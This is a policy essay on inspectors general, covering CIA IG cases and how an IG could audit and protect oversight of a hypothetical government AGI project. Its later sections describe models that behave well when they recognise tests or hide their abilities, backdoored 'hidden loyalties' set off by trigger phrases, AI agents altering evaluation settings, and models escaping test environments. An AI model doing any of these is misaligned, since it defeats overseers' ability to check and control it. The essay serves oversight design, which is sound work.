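In their view, the IG did best with small, isolated problems. In March 1995 a congressman revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll was suspected of ordering two killings, including that of an American innkeeper. President Clinton asked the IG to investigate, and the IG found that CIA officers had withheld information from American ambassadors, Congress and their own headquarters. By September an internal board had recommended dismissing two officers and demoting or disciplining ten more, and the director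 had promised tougher standards for choosing informants.

Larger failures had milder consequences. After the IG spent eight months investigating how the CIA had missed Aldrich Ames, the officer who spied for Moscow, the director did not dismiss, demote or suspend anyone. In 2001 CIA spotters helped Peru's military shoot down a plane that turned out to be carrying American missionaries, killing two people. The IG reported in 2008 that officers had repeatedly broken the rules for such operations and that the CIA had obstructed investigations by Congress and the Justice Department. Sixteen current and former employees received minimal discipline.

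Check and Radsan partly blame the IG for this, because a director would find it easier to punish powerful people if the IG had recommended it. That seems fair for the report on the 2001 attacks, where Congress had specifically asked about accountability. It is less fair for Peru, where the IG was blunt and the agency's managers disagreed.

They also complain that reporters repeatedly uncovered major stories before the IG did. One of their examples is the CIA's secret prisons, which *The Washington Post* revealed in November 2005 and which they say the IG had not investigated before then. This is too harsh, because Helgerson had finished his review of interrogations in those prisons 18 months earlier, but it was classified and the public didn't know about it. An IG who reports secretly to Congress will often look slower than a newspaper. Their criticism is stronger for the NSA's program, which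 even the IG wasn't told about for ten months.

In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar asked whether IGs protect people whose rights the government has violated in the name of national security. She studied several IG reviews of counterterrorism after 2001 and was more positive than Check and Radsan about what IGs uncovered. At their best, IGs made secret practices public, identified violations that no court had ruled on, and got agencies to change their rules. But they seldom obtained remedies for the victims or held senior officials responsible. Sinnar saw IGs as a useful addition to courts and Congress but a poor replacement for either.

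Both studies found that IGs are better at establishing facts than at securing consequences for the people responsible. This is roughly what one would expect, since IGs can recommend action but can't order it.

All of this rests on very few cases. Check and Radsan had fewer than ten public incidents to work with, and those were not a fair sample of the office's work. An audit that fixes a problem in a secret program will probably never become public, and neither will an abuse that no one reports. The known cases could therefore make the CIA's IG look worse than it is, because outsiders mostly hear about disasters. They could also make it look better, because outsiders don't hear about the programs the IG never found. No one can count the officers who decided not to break a rule because the IG might find out. Check and Radsan suspect that many failures never make the headlines, but they admit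 that this is speculation.

### Does backing from Congress explain success?

Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions that an IG is especially powerful when an inquiry has bipartisan support in Congress. He contrasted Stebbins, an acting official who had that support, with Moring, whom the Senate had confirmed but who faced no apparent bipartisan pressure to examine the boat strikes.

The other cases are a reasonable test of this, though a small one:

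| Inquiry | Who started it | Time taken | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA interrogations | The IG, after CIA officials raised concerns | 16 months | The CIA adopted five to eight of ten recommendations |
| CIA before the 2001 attacks | Congress, by request | Nearly three years | No discipline |
| Warrantless surveillance | Congress, by law | One year | Public account of a program that had already changed |
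| Signal messages | Both parties' leaders on a Senate committee | Eight months | Hegseth kept his job |
| Iran war | Congress, by a standing law | Four months | Official confirmation of the shortages |
| Boat strikes | The DoD IG | Unfinished on 30 June 2026 | Strikes continued |

The surveillance review supports Goldsmith. The NSA's IG did not learn about the program for months, but six years later a law required five IGs to review it together. The Iran report also supports him, as he argues himself. Asked why an IG whom Hegseth had endorsed would publish such awkward facts, Goldsmith answers that Congress required it.

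The report on the 2001 attacks is the clearest case against him. Members of both parties kept pressing for it, yet two CIA directors delayed it for almost a year and Helgerson left out any advice about discipline. The interrogation review also fits the theory poorly. It was probably the boldest thing the CIA's IG has done, and it began because a manager and employees inside the agency were worried. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026) reports that the DoD IG's office said its boat-strike evaluation was not a response to a congressional query either. Goldsmith wrote about Moring's freeze before that evaluation became public.

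Senators from both parties tend to demand an investigation when something embarrassing is already in the news, and the same embarrassment makes it risky to shut the investigation down. Goldsmith cites both the bipartisan demand and the embarrassment to explain the Signal report, but it's impossible to tell from one case how much each mattered.

His claim holds up better in a narrower form, since support from Congress seems to help most when it is a legal duty with a deadline. The surveillance law gave the IGs one year, and section 419 requires a report every quarter. The request about the 2001 attacks appeared in the findings of a congressional inquiry, which a director could treat as negotiable. An IG with a statutory deadline can tell an angry agency head, as Fine did, that the decision was not the IG's to make.

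Legal duties also have a weakness, because they cover only what Congress thought to ask for. Section 419 applies to the boat strikes too, and Moring's office has produced the quarterly reports it requires. DoD OIG counted at least 19 boats struck and an estimated 56 people killed between April and June 2026, mostly by adding up the government's own public statements. Whether the military had chosen those boats properly was a question for the separate evaluation. No law required Moring to open that evaluation, and he could have left it frozen.

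## What would an inspector general have to check in a government AGI project?

As of December 2026, the US government has no publicly known project to build AGI, so no IG has audited one. IGs have examined smaller uses of AI, though, and they would ask many of the same questions about an AGI project that they already ask about weapons programs, such as who has access and where the money went. The new questions would be about the model itself and whether anyone has good reason to trust it.

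### What exists and what is only proposed

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI before China does. Congress has not created one.

The closest thing to an AGI project that the government has announced is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, says it will use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is different from building AGI, but the department has large computers, national laboratories and long experience keeping secrets, so an AGI project could plausibly grow out of the mission.

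The Defense Department mostly buys AI from companies. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, an internal website that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian workers can use the site (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Intelligence agencies buy AI too, but outsiders know much less about their contracts.

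In October 2026 Trump also set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the new DNI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members. The task force coordinates federal work on AI and does not build models.

### Which inspector general would have jurisdiction?

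The answer depends on which agency runs the project or pays for it.

| Where the project sits | Who could audit it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department | DoD IG | The secretary can stop work that needs sensitive information |
| A defense intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency | The agency's IG, the DoD IG and possibly the IC IG | The offices must agree on who leads |
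| Energy Department | Energy IG | The secretary can withhold nuclear and intelligence information |
| CIA | CIA IG, possibly the IC IG | The director can stop any inquiry |
| Office of the DNI | IC IG | The DNI can stop any inquiry |
| A company under contract | IG of the agency that signed the contract | Work the company pays for itself |
| The White House | Nobody | The Executive Office of the President has no IG |

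White House involvement could limit an IG's access even if the project formally belonged to a department. Under the executive order on the Genesis Mission, the Secretary of Energy carries out the work, but the president's science adviser provides its "general leadership", according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The Energy IG could read the adviser's instructions once they reached the department, but would have no right to the White House papers explaining them. The Super Intelligence Force raises a similar problem because it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The IC IG could argue that the force falls within the DNI's responsibilities because the DNI, Clayton, chairs it. A White House lawyer would probably answer that Clayton does so as an adviser to the president.

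If the Energy Department trained a model on nuclear weapon designs, the model might be able to reproduce them. The secretary could therefore claim that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are Restricted Data. The secretary could then withhold the weights, which are the most important thing for the inspector general to audit, along with many of the model's answers.

A company under contract has no IG of its own. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a model, the DoD IG can subpoena the training records. But if the Pentagon only buys the use of a finished model, as it does on GenAI.mil, the company could argue that it trained the model with its own money and doesn't have to tell the government how. The IG could reply that the department needs to know whether software used by millions of its workers is safe. That seems fair, but a court might have to decide how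 many of the company's records the IG could demand.

A government AGI project would probably involve several of these organizations. Suppose an Energy laboratory houses the computers, a company trains the model, the National Security Agency guards the weights, and the Pentagon is the first user. The Energy IG could audit the laboratory, the National Security Agency's IG could audit the security, and the DoD IG could audit the Pentagon's use of the model. Even if all three did good work, nobody might check whether the officers using the model learned of a failed safety test at the laboratory. Congress could prevent this by naming a lead IG in the law that funds the project, much as it provides for one in long military operations abroad.

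### Safety tests

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that they deceive users or ignore instructions. An inspector general would check whether the project ran these tests and acted on the results before it continued training the model or used it.

Suppose the project's rules say that once a model can break into a well-defended computer network, training must stop until the managers approve new safeguards. On 2 March, testers report that the latest version can do this. The computing center's log shows that training resumed on 4 March, but the managers don't approve new safeguards until 12 March. By comparing these dates, an auditor who knows nothing about AI can see that the project broke its own rule for eight days.

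That audit needs the written rule, the dated test report, the signed decision and the computing log. It also needs proof that the testers examined the right version of the model. A digital fingerprint can provide this. It is a short code calculated from the file of model weights, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A software engineer can check in minutes that the fingerprint in the test report matches that of the model in use.

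Judging the tests themselves is much harder. Testers who give up too early will underestimate what a model can do, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Only people who design such tests professionally can tell whether a reassuring result is credible.

The auditor's checks on how models are used should also cover use inside the project. A secret AGI project might never release anything to the public, and could have thousands of copies of a model writing code and running experiments long before anyone outside heard of it.

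In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI changed evaluation settings, so an auditor needs records that the project's own systems cannot alter. One way is to copy every log, as it is produced, to storage outside the project that accepts new entries but prevents edits to old ones. The project has to set this up at the start because an auditor cannot recover logs that were never saved.

### Access to the weights

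Anyone who copies the model's weights can run it without the project's safeguards. The auditor therefore needs a list of every copy and its location, a list of the accounts that can open each copy, including those that belong to AI agents, and the server's own record of which accounts have opened it.

An auditor would usually work from samples. They might pick 20 people who have left the project and check that the project closed their accounts, then pick 50 occasions when someone opened the weights and ask why. This work requires computer security auditors, whom large IG offices already employ. The most likely weak spot is the few administrators who maintain the system, since they can often open files without appearing on the normal access list and may be able to delete the evidence afterward.

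### Orders and hidden loyalties

An official who wants to use an agency illegally normally needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse or report it to the IG. A capable model that obeyed one official could replace those people. The IG should therefore find out who may give the model orders, which orders need a second person's approval, and whether the approval rule applies to the head of the agency.

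The project should have a written delegation of authority, which a lawyer can read. The auditor must then compare it with the standing instructions that engineers give the model before anyone uses it, the history of changes to those instructions, and the log of orders the model received. A software engineer can make that comparison. The log might run to millions of entries, so the inspector general's office would probably need AI to search it, and it would be unwise to use the model under audit.

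A model could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone secretly trained it to favor a person or group. The culprit might add a few thousand training examples that make the model follow his or her orders whenever a certain phrase appears, but the model would still look normal in every ordinary test.

An IG's office could look for this in two ways, and it is much better prepared for the first, which is to examine the training process. It would use the training data with a record of where each part came from, the history of changes to the training code, and the name of whoever approved each change. Auditors have long checked that no employee can both request a payment and approve it, and they could apply the same principle by checking that nobody can alter the training alone. The office would need an engineer to explain the records, but not a new kind of auditing.

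The other way is to examine the model. The IG would need machine learning specialists, the model's weights, and copies saved at earlier stages of training. The specialists could try many possible triggers, study the calculations inside the model, and compare versions to see when its behavior changed. They could still miss a trigger, so the records of who changed what are probably the better protection, provided the project keeps them from the first day. An engineer who controlled both the training and the records could defeat both methods.

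### Incidents

AI companies have recently had incidents that an IG would want to know about. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

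An auditor should begin with the raw alerts from the systems that monitor the model, along with staff messages from the same days, because incident reports leave out whatever the project decided not to report. The auditor should then trace what happened to a sample of the alerts, checking whether anyone investigated them, who decided that an alert was harmless, and whether the serious cases reached the agency head and Congress. An experienced investigator can do most of this, with an engineer to explain the alerts.

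The inspector general should also check that every report has a reader with the right access. Some reports on the National Security Agency's surveillance program had no such reader, and a small, secret AGI project could easily repeat that mistake.

### Spending

The most familiar part of the audit is checking whether the project spent its money lawfully. A financial auditor can read all the records involved: the appropriation, any classified annex that explains it, the contracts and the invoices.

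In an AGI project, an inspector general would also have to check the log of computing time, because the spending on computers can be in order while the computers do something Congress never approved. If Congress paid for a model to help design new materials, and 60% of the computing time went to a model that writes cyberattacks, the invoices would look the same as if the materials model had used all of it. To catch this, the office needs an engineer who can tell from the log which jobs ran, how large they were and which model each one trained.

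### What inspectors general have already audited

The most relevant published work is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Robert Storch's staff examined how the Pentagon's central AI office governs and buys AI, and found that the office was behind schedule. They recommended that it finish and publish an implementation plan to guide work with the rest of the department on performance measures, according to Executive Gov. They also wanted officials to review the department's existing AI guidance and decide what to drop or combine into a single policy.

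These are sensible recommendations about management, but following them would not reveal whether any particular model was dangerous. The pace of evaluation is also a worry. Storch's office issued the report in November 2024, and its successors announced the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) 19 months later. Two months later, the Pentagon gave 3 million people access to two more chatbots. An AGI project could train several generations of models between an evaluation and its follow-up.

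In February 2026 the office also finished a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven, a military AI program that finds objects of interest in satellite and drone images. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists the report as classified, with no redacted version. So at least one IG can get access to a sensitive AI program and complete a review, but outsiders can't tell how thorough the review was. If an IG reported on an AGI project, the public would probably see only the report's title and date.

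Another audit resembles what an IG would do to protect a model's weights. It covered Advana, a Pentagon data platform that collects information from 437 other systems. MeriTalk reports that the AI office had failed to implement several required controls on the connections between them. The auditors found this by ordinary methods, comparing the required controls with those in place.

The Department of Veterans Affairs IG came closer to examining safety. According to FedScoop, its staff found that the department had given clinicians AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety" and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. They did the work between October 2025 and February 2026, under Cheryl Mason. The report is a small piece of evidence that an office with a politically connected leader can still publish unwelcome findings about AI.

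No comparable report by the IC IG or the CIA's IG seems to be public, though neither has to publish. The known audits all examined AI that an agency was buying, using or managing. None tested how a company or laboratory trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### What the office could answer now

Each part of the audit contains some questions for the staff IGs already have and some for people they mostly lack.

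| Subject | An IG's office can answer now | Needs technical staff or outside evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests | Did managers have the results, and follow their own rules, before going ahead? | Were the tests good enough to find a dangerous ability? |
| Weights | Who has permission to open them, and why? | Could a skilled attacker, or the model itself, get around the controls? |
| Orders | Who has legal authority, and who signed? | Does the running model refuse orders from anyone else? |
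| Hidden loyalties | Could one employee change the training alone? | Does the model secretly favor someone? |
| Incidents | Did known incidents reach the right officials? | What did the monitoring systems miss? |
| Spending | Do contracts and invoices match the appropriation? | What did the computers actually train? |

An office that could answer only the questions in the middle column would still be worth having. Most of the failures that IGs documented in the CIA's interrogations and the surveillance program were of this ordinary kind. But an auditor who confirmed that every test took place on time, without knowing that the tests were too easy, could falsely reassure Congress.

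An IG may have difficulty hiring the experts it lacks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. That office is part of the department's management, but an IG would be looking for similar people. Any outside expert the IG hired would need a clearance and the project's permission to be read in, and a manager who disliked the audit could delay both.

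An IG's office probably needs only five or six engineers who understand how companies train and test models. They could read most of the records in the table and would know when to bring in a specialist. Without any such engineers, the office would have to ask the project's own staff to explain the evidence against them.

### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently promised to build something like an audit system of their own. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have:

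- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Like the internal team, an IG works inside the organization, but the IG reports to someone other than the organization's managers, as the external auditor does. In a government project, the congressional committees would take the place of the board.

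Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to set up the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board review by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose the auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

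The accord could still help an IG. If an agency wrote the same four requirements into its contract with a company, the IG could obtain the external auditor's report and would not have to repeat every test. It could then focus on what the company and the agency did about the results.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterward. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

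*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of the work. Two rival bills would rely on independent organizations for the testing instead.

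Government evaluators would have the technical skills that IG offices lack. They would test models before internal use, so they could catch problems in a system that never reached the public. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The draft is also aimed at companies, so Congress might have to state explicitly that the evaluators could enter an Energy Department laboratory that trained a model with its own staff.

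An IG would still be needed alongside the evaluators. The evaluators would judge whether a model was dangerous, but the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president, would decide whether to block it. If the secretary allowed a dangerous model to proceed, the Commerce Department's IG could find the evaluators' warning, establish who had read it and tell Congress. The IG of the agency running the project could examine why that agency wanted to go ahead.

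## Could an inspector general's office survive pressure from a government AGI project?

The office would probably survive, but officials could stop an awkward inquiry in at least seven ways, and they would face almost no consequences for using the least visible ones. A hypothetical case shows how they could do this.

Suppose the Defense Department starts an AGI project on 1 March 2027 as a special access program and hires a private company to train the model. The project's rules require eight safety tests before anyone uses a new model, even inside the project. On 3 May the managers, who are behind schedule, put a new model to work on the project's own code after only six tests, skipping the ones that check whether it can break out of its test environment and whether it hides its abilities. On 10 May an engineer at the company decides to tell the DoD IG.

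The engineer has few alternatives. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) forbids contractors to give program material to members of Congress unless the director of the department's special access office approves. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree so much about the risks of AI.

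### The inspector general never hears of the program

The IG may first learn of the project from the engineer's call. Without that call there would be no inquiry, even though no official had refused the IG anything. The NSA's IG did not know about the warrantless surveillance program for ten months, and nobody seems to have been punished for that.

Other people in the department would know about the project. The deputy secretary chairs a committee that oversees all special access programs, and its members include the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the deputy heads of the armed services, but not the IG. Two failed secret programs, the A-12 naval aircraft and the Timber Wind nuclear rocket, both led to IG audits, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but waiting for a visible failure is a poor plan for AGI.

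Congress could fix this with a small change, by requiring that the IG get a copy of a notice that is already mandatory. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the secretary to notify the defense committees 30 days before a program starts, and the secretary cannot waive that notice. A project at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that builds nuclear weapons, would need a stricter rule, because the U.S. Code lets that agency's head waive the 30-day notice.

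### The staff are not read in

The IG now requests access for five people. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires someone already in the program to nominate them and an access official to approve them. In the more restricted of the department's two groups of programs, that official can be the program's own manager, so the person who skipped the tests might decide when the auditors can start.

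The IG could bypass the manager and ask the director of the special access office, who can normally approve access to any program. The policy also counts oversight as a reason for access, and a Department of Defense security manual states that none of its rules may impair the IG's duties. But an older rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), was clearer. It said that employees with audit or investigative duties "must be deemed to have need to know", though an access official still had to agree. The access rules in the 2024 version omit that sentence.

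A manager risks little by approving an IG's request slowly. The IG must tell Congress about an unreasonable refusal if the information is still missing after 30 days, but a manager who keeps asking for more paperwork has not clearly refused. By contrast, Joseph Cuffari's list of refusals at Homeland Security at least led to a public argument with senators.

A deadline for approving cleared auditors would help. If the project took longer than three days, the law could treat the delay as a refusal. Each year, the deputy secretary of defense also approves a list of posts whose holders can see every special access program. Congress could require that list to include the DoD IG and one deputy.

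### The secretary orders the inquiry to stop

Suppose the auditors gain access, but on 1 June the secretary uses the prohibition power to stop them, arguing that the inquiry could reveal the model's abilities to China. The IG would have to write to Congress by 1 July, and the secretary could have until 31 July to give reasons.

The legal risk is small, but the secretary has to sign the order. If the model later did serious damage, investigators would ask for that order first. This may be one reason the only publicly documented use of such a power is Janet Reno's.

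The political cost falls if the project is a waived program, because almost nobody who received the IG's statement could discuss it.

Congress could let the secretary delay a safety inquiry but not ban it. Each delay would last 14 days and require a new explanation. This would allow for a real emergency, such as an operation in progress, while making a long delay harder to defend with each extension.

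### The office lacks the staff

If the inquiry continues, the managers can simply say that the two missing tests duplicated the other six. An auditor can prove that the rules required eight tests, but judging whether six were enough requires an engineer. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing IG offices or GAO have the technical expertise for this work, and notes that people who know both AI and auditing are rare.

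Many IG offices have already lost staff, so an IG could lack the engineers to oversee an AGI project without the administration doing anything new. The administration also would not have to explain to Congress why the IG could not hire them. A separate budget and higher pay limits would help. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests hiring from independent groups that test AI models, such as METR, and from risk management in other dangerous industries.

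### The report stays classified

In September the IG reports that the managers broke the project's rules, and the department keeps the report classified. Keeping it classified is legal, and it is partly reasonable because a description of what the model can do might help an enemy.

Some information can still get out. The DoD IG once published only the title of a classified evaluation of how well contractors protected special access programs. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, requested the report in April 2019 and received a redacted copy that August (The Black Vault, *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program*, 2019).

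Congress could require a public page with answers to a few fixed questions: whether the project ran every test its rules required, whether the auditors saw everything they asked for, and whether anyone stopped or delayed them. The answers would reveal little about how the model works. If the project's existence were secret, the page would have to go to Congress instead.

### The president fires the inspector general

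The president could end the IG's part in the inquiry at any time. In January 2025, Trump fired inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice, and the only legal consequence so far is a possible award of back pay.

Firing one IG during a safety inquiry would look worse than firing 17 at once, but only to people who knew about the inquiry. The political damage would also depend on which party controlled Congress. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that divided government gives Congress more reason to oversee the executive. A hostile committee chair could hold hearings and put pressure on the project's budget, but could not reinstate the IG.

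After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot forbid a president from firing an IG, so it should try to make the firing useless as a way to stop an investigation. An acting IG must already report on unfinished work within 15 days of a removal. If an auditor outside the executive branch also had copies of the evidence, the case would not depend on the IG staying in office.

### An ally takes over

The president's most attractive option may be to wait for the IG to resign and then nominate a friend, because the office would keep issuing reports and appear to work normally. The new IG could legally read the file and choose to examine only whether the project's testing schedule is efficient. The public might not learn of this choice. Platte Moring's freeze on the boat-strike proposal became public only because of news reports.

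Fixed questions are the best remedy here too. Moring published awkward facts about the Iran war because a law required the report, and Goldsmith points out that Trump could have fired Moring over it but did not. An ally who has to state by 30 June whether the project ran all its tests must answer yes, answer no or visibly avoid the question. Answering yes falsely is dangerous because an engineer who knows the truth could expose the lie.

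### A stronger design

Present law puts the most pressure on officials who issue a formal order or fire someone. They can more safely keep quiet about the program, delay access, leave posts empty or appoint an ally, because Congress may have nothing to react to. A better law would force someone to report these things as well. It could:

- name an auditor with authority over every agency and contractor in the project
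- require the project to read in the auditor's staff before training starts
- set dates and events that trigger a report
- require notice of any refusal, within 24 hours, to the leaders of both parties in Congress
- give the auditor a separate budget and engineers whom the project's managers cannot remove
- give GAO the same access, as a second auditor that answers to Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the auditor be a special inspector general, whose office Congress creates for one program. Congress created such offices for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which rescued banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A special IG could follow an AGI project from a Department of Energy laboratory to the Pentagon without a dispute over jurisdiction. But the office would start with no staff, and the president would probably choose its head, so it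 would need the other protections as much as the DoD IG does.

A president could start an AGI project by executive order, so there may be no founding law. Forethought expects the government to design any such project in a crisis, which would favor plans that already exist. It also notes that Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and adds other measures to them fairly easily. Legislation drafted now could go into the next such bill after a project began.

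Access should include people as well as files. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, recommends that overseers talk to the project's researchers "directly and constantly". Dozens of people in companies and government told Gladstone that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. In the hypothetical case, an auditor who spoke to the testers every week would probably have heard about the missing tests without the engineer's call.

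Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders and the auditors every quarter, whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Another sensible trigger would be the day before anyone first uses a new model.

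Notices about refusals should go to people who can act on them. The U.S. Code already defines congressional leadership to include the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the speaker of the House and the House minority leader. Each can nominate one staff member for access to the Department of Defense's special access programs, though a waived program might need extra approval. The law should also let the IG send these notices without first alerting the project. At present, employees with access to a special access program must notify the department's special access officials when they intend to brief Congress about it.

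Protecting the engineers' jobs should be easier than protecting the IG's, because *Slaughter* concerned a senior official and most auditors are ordinary employees. The law would also have to protect the engineers' security clearances, since an engineer without one can't read classified files.

The Defense Department gives GAO access to special access programs one project at a time, after consulting the senior members of the defense committees. The department can skip that consultation if a law has already assigned GAO the task, so naming GAO in the founding law would save time. GAO would still need its own engineers, and the president could resist giving it intelligence records.

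### How quickly would Congress hear?

If the secretary stopped the inquiry on 1 June, the two systems would compare like this:

| Event | Present law | Stronger design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors get access | When the project approves them | Before 1 March |
| Auditors learn that two tests are missing | 10 May, from the engineer | 2 May, from the report due before first use |
| Congress learns of the secretary's order | By 1 July | 2 June |
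| Congress gets the secretary's reasons | By 31 July | 8 June |

Sixty days is a long time in AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse cites two OpenAI models released months apart, o1 and o3, which scored 2% and 25% on a very hard mathematics test. If the hypothetical project doubled its effective compute every two months, it would complete a doubling before the secretary had to explain the order, and the model Congress read about might already have been replaced.

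The government can send warnings much faster when it wants to. In 1959 it set up the CRITIC system to carry urgent intelligence to the president. According to a declassified history that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the first year. She proposes a similar system to warn of dangerous AI abilities. Notice of a blocked audit is less urgent, but it could easily arrive within a day.

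Fast notice still depends on someone seeing the problem. The hypothetical inquiry began with an engineer, and a project that used AI agents to run its tests might have no engineer in a position to report a problem. Forethought warns that human overseers will struggle to keep up with AI, but adds that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they leave detailed records. It proposes software that flags suspicious activity to bodies outside the agency, such as a court or a congressional committee.

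### What writers on AGI projects think of internal oversight

These writers mostly agree that a government project needs oversight from the start, but they put different amounts of trust in people inside it.

Gladstone AI relays a former senior intelligence executive's suggestion for an AI control ombudsman, a full-time technical expert who would have some authority over how the project develops and uses its models and would report directly to the project's leaders. An ombudsman could act faster than an IG and might have stopped the managers on 3 May. But if the leaders themselves wanted to skip the tests, the ombudsman would be reporting the problem to the people who caused it.

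Hastings-Woodhouse wants both an internal auditor and a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. The teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before using it internally. In the hypothetical case, the managers would have had to break the law to go ahead. This gives the board a real advantage over an IG, who can only report. But she wrote before *Slaughter*, and a board that can forbid a training run would be using executive power, so the president could probably fire its members.

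Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* is the most skeptical of internal audits. It argues that a single national project would make it easier for a small group to seize power using AI. The project's staff might know far more than anyone else about how to hide a secret loyalty in a model. The project's own audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might have the same loyalty. Forethought therefore wants several bodies to oversee the project, including congressional committees, courts and ideally allied countries, and members of all major parties to receive information.

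This is a good argument for a second auditor, but GAO would face the same technical gap. An outside model could help GAO check the project's work, unless the project's models were so far ahead that it missed problems. Forethought also suggests that removing top officials might require the legislature's approval. US courts would probably strike down such a requirement, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in *Myers* in 1926.

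A president could dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who might abuse power are opportunists who would act only if it were easy, and that removing a safeguard would alert others who stood to lose from it. This argument applies well to the managers in the hypothetical case, who skipped two tests to save time and might not have done so with an auditor watching, but less well to a president who has already decided to break the law.

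### Objections

Each auditor is another person who could leak. Gladstone AI says that experts could pass on valuable technical secrets in a ten-minute conversation, and that a project would have to tightly restrict information about its major decisions. The Department of Defense's policy also limits access to as few people as necessary. But the design needs perhaps ten auditors, and they could read the records on the project's premises without copying the model. The department already has a process that gives auditors the information they need while limiting detailed briefings. Some risk would remain, since someone who can read every log is a good target for a foreign spy, so the project would have to watch its auditors as closely as its engineers.

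Another worry is that oversight would slow the project while China catches up. Gladstone AI accepts that checks and balances take time. An IG's audit would add little delay, because training can continue while auditors read the logs. The eight safety tests take longer, but the project's own rules require them, and if they are too slow, the managers should change the rules openly. Gladstone AI also argues that credible oversight would help the United States win allies in a race. That is possible, though allies might care more about access to the technology.

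One objection to this design is that voters elect the president but not the IG, and *Slaughter* gives that objection legal force. But the president would still run the project, decide what to do about each finding and be able to fire the auditor. The main new limit is that the president could not hide a refusal from Congress, which voters also elect. A president might challenge even that limit by claiming a constitutional right to control secrets, and the outcome would be uncertain.

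The hardest problem is that an IG's report could give false reassurance. Congress might approve more money because an IG had confirmed that the project ran all eight tests, even though the tests were too easy or the model had recognized them and behaved well. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that safety measures which only appear to work can hide larger failures. An IG can reduce this danger by stating in each report what the office did not check and whether anyone on its staff was qualified to judge the tests. These limits should appear on the first page, since a busy member of Congress may read no further.
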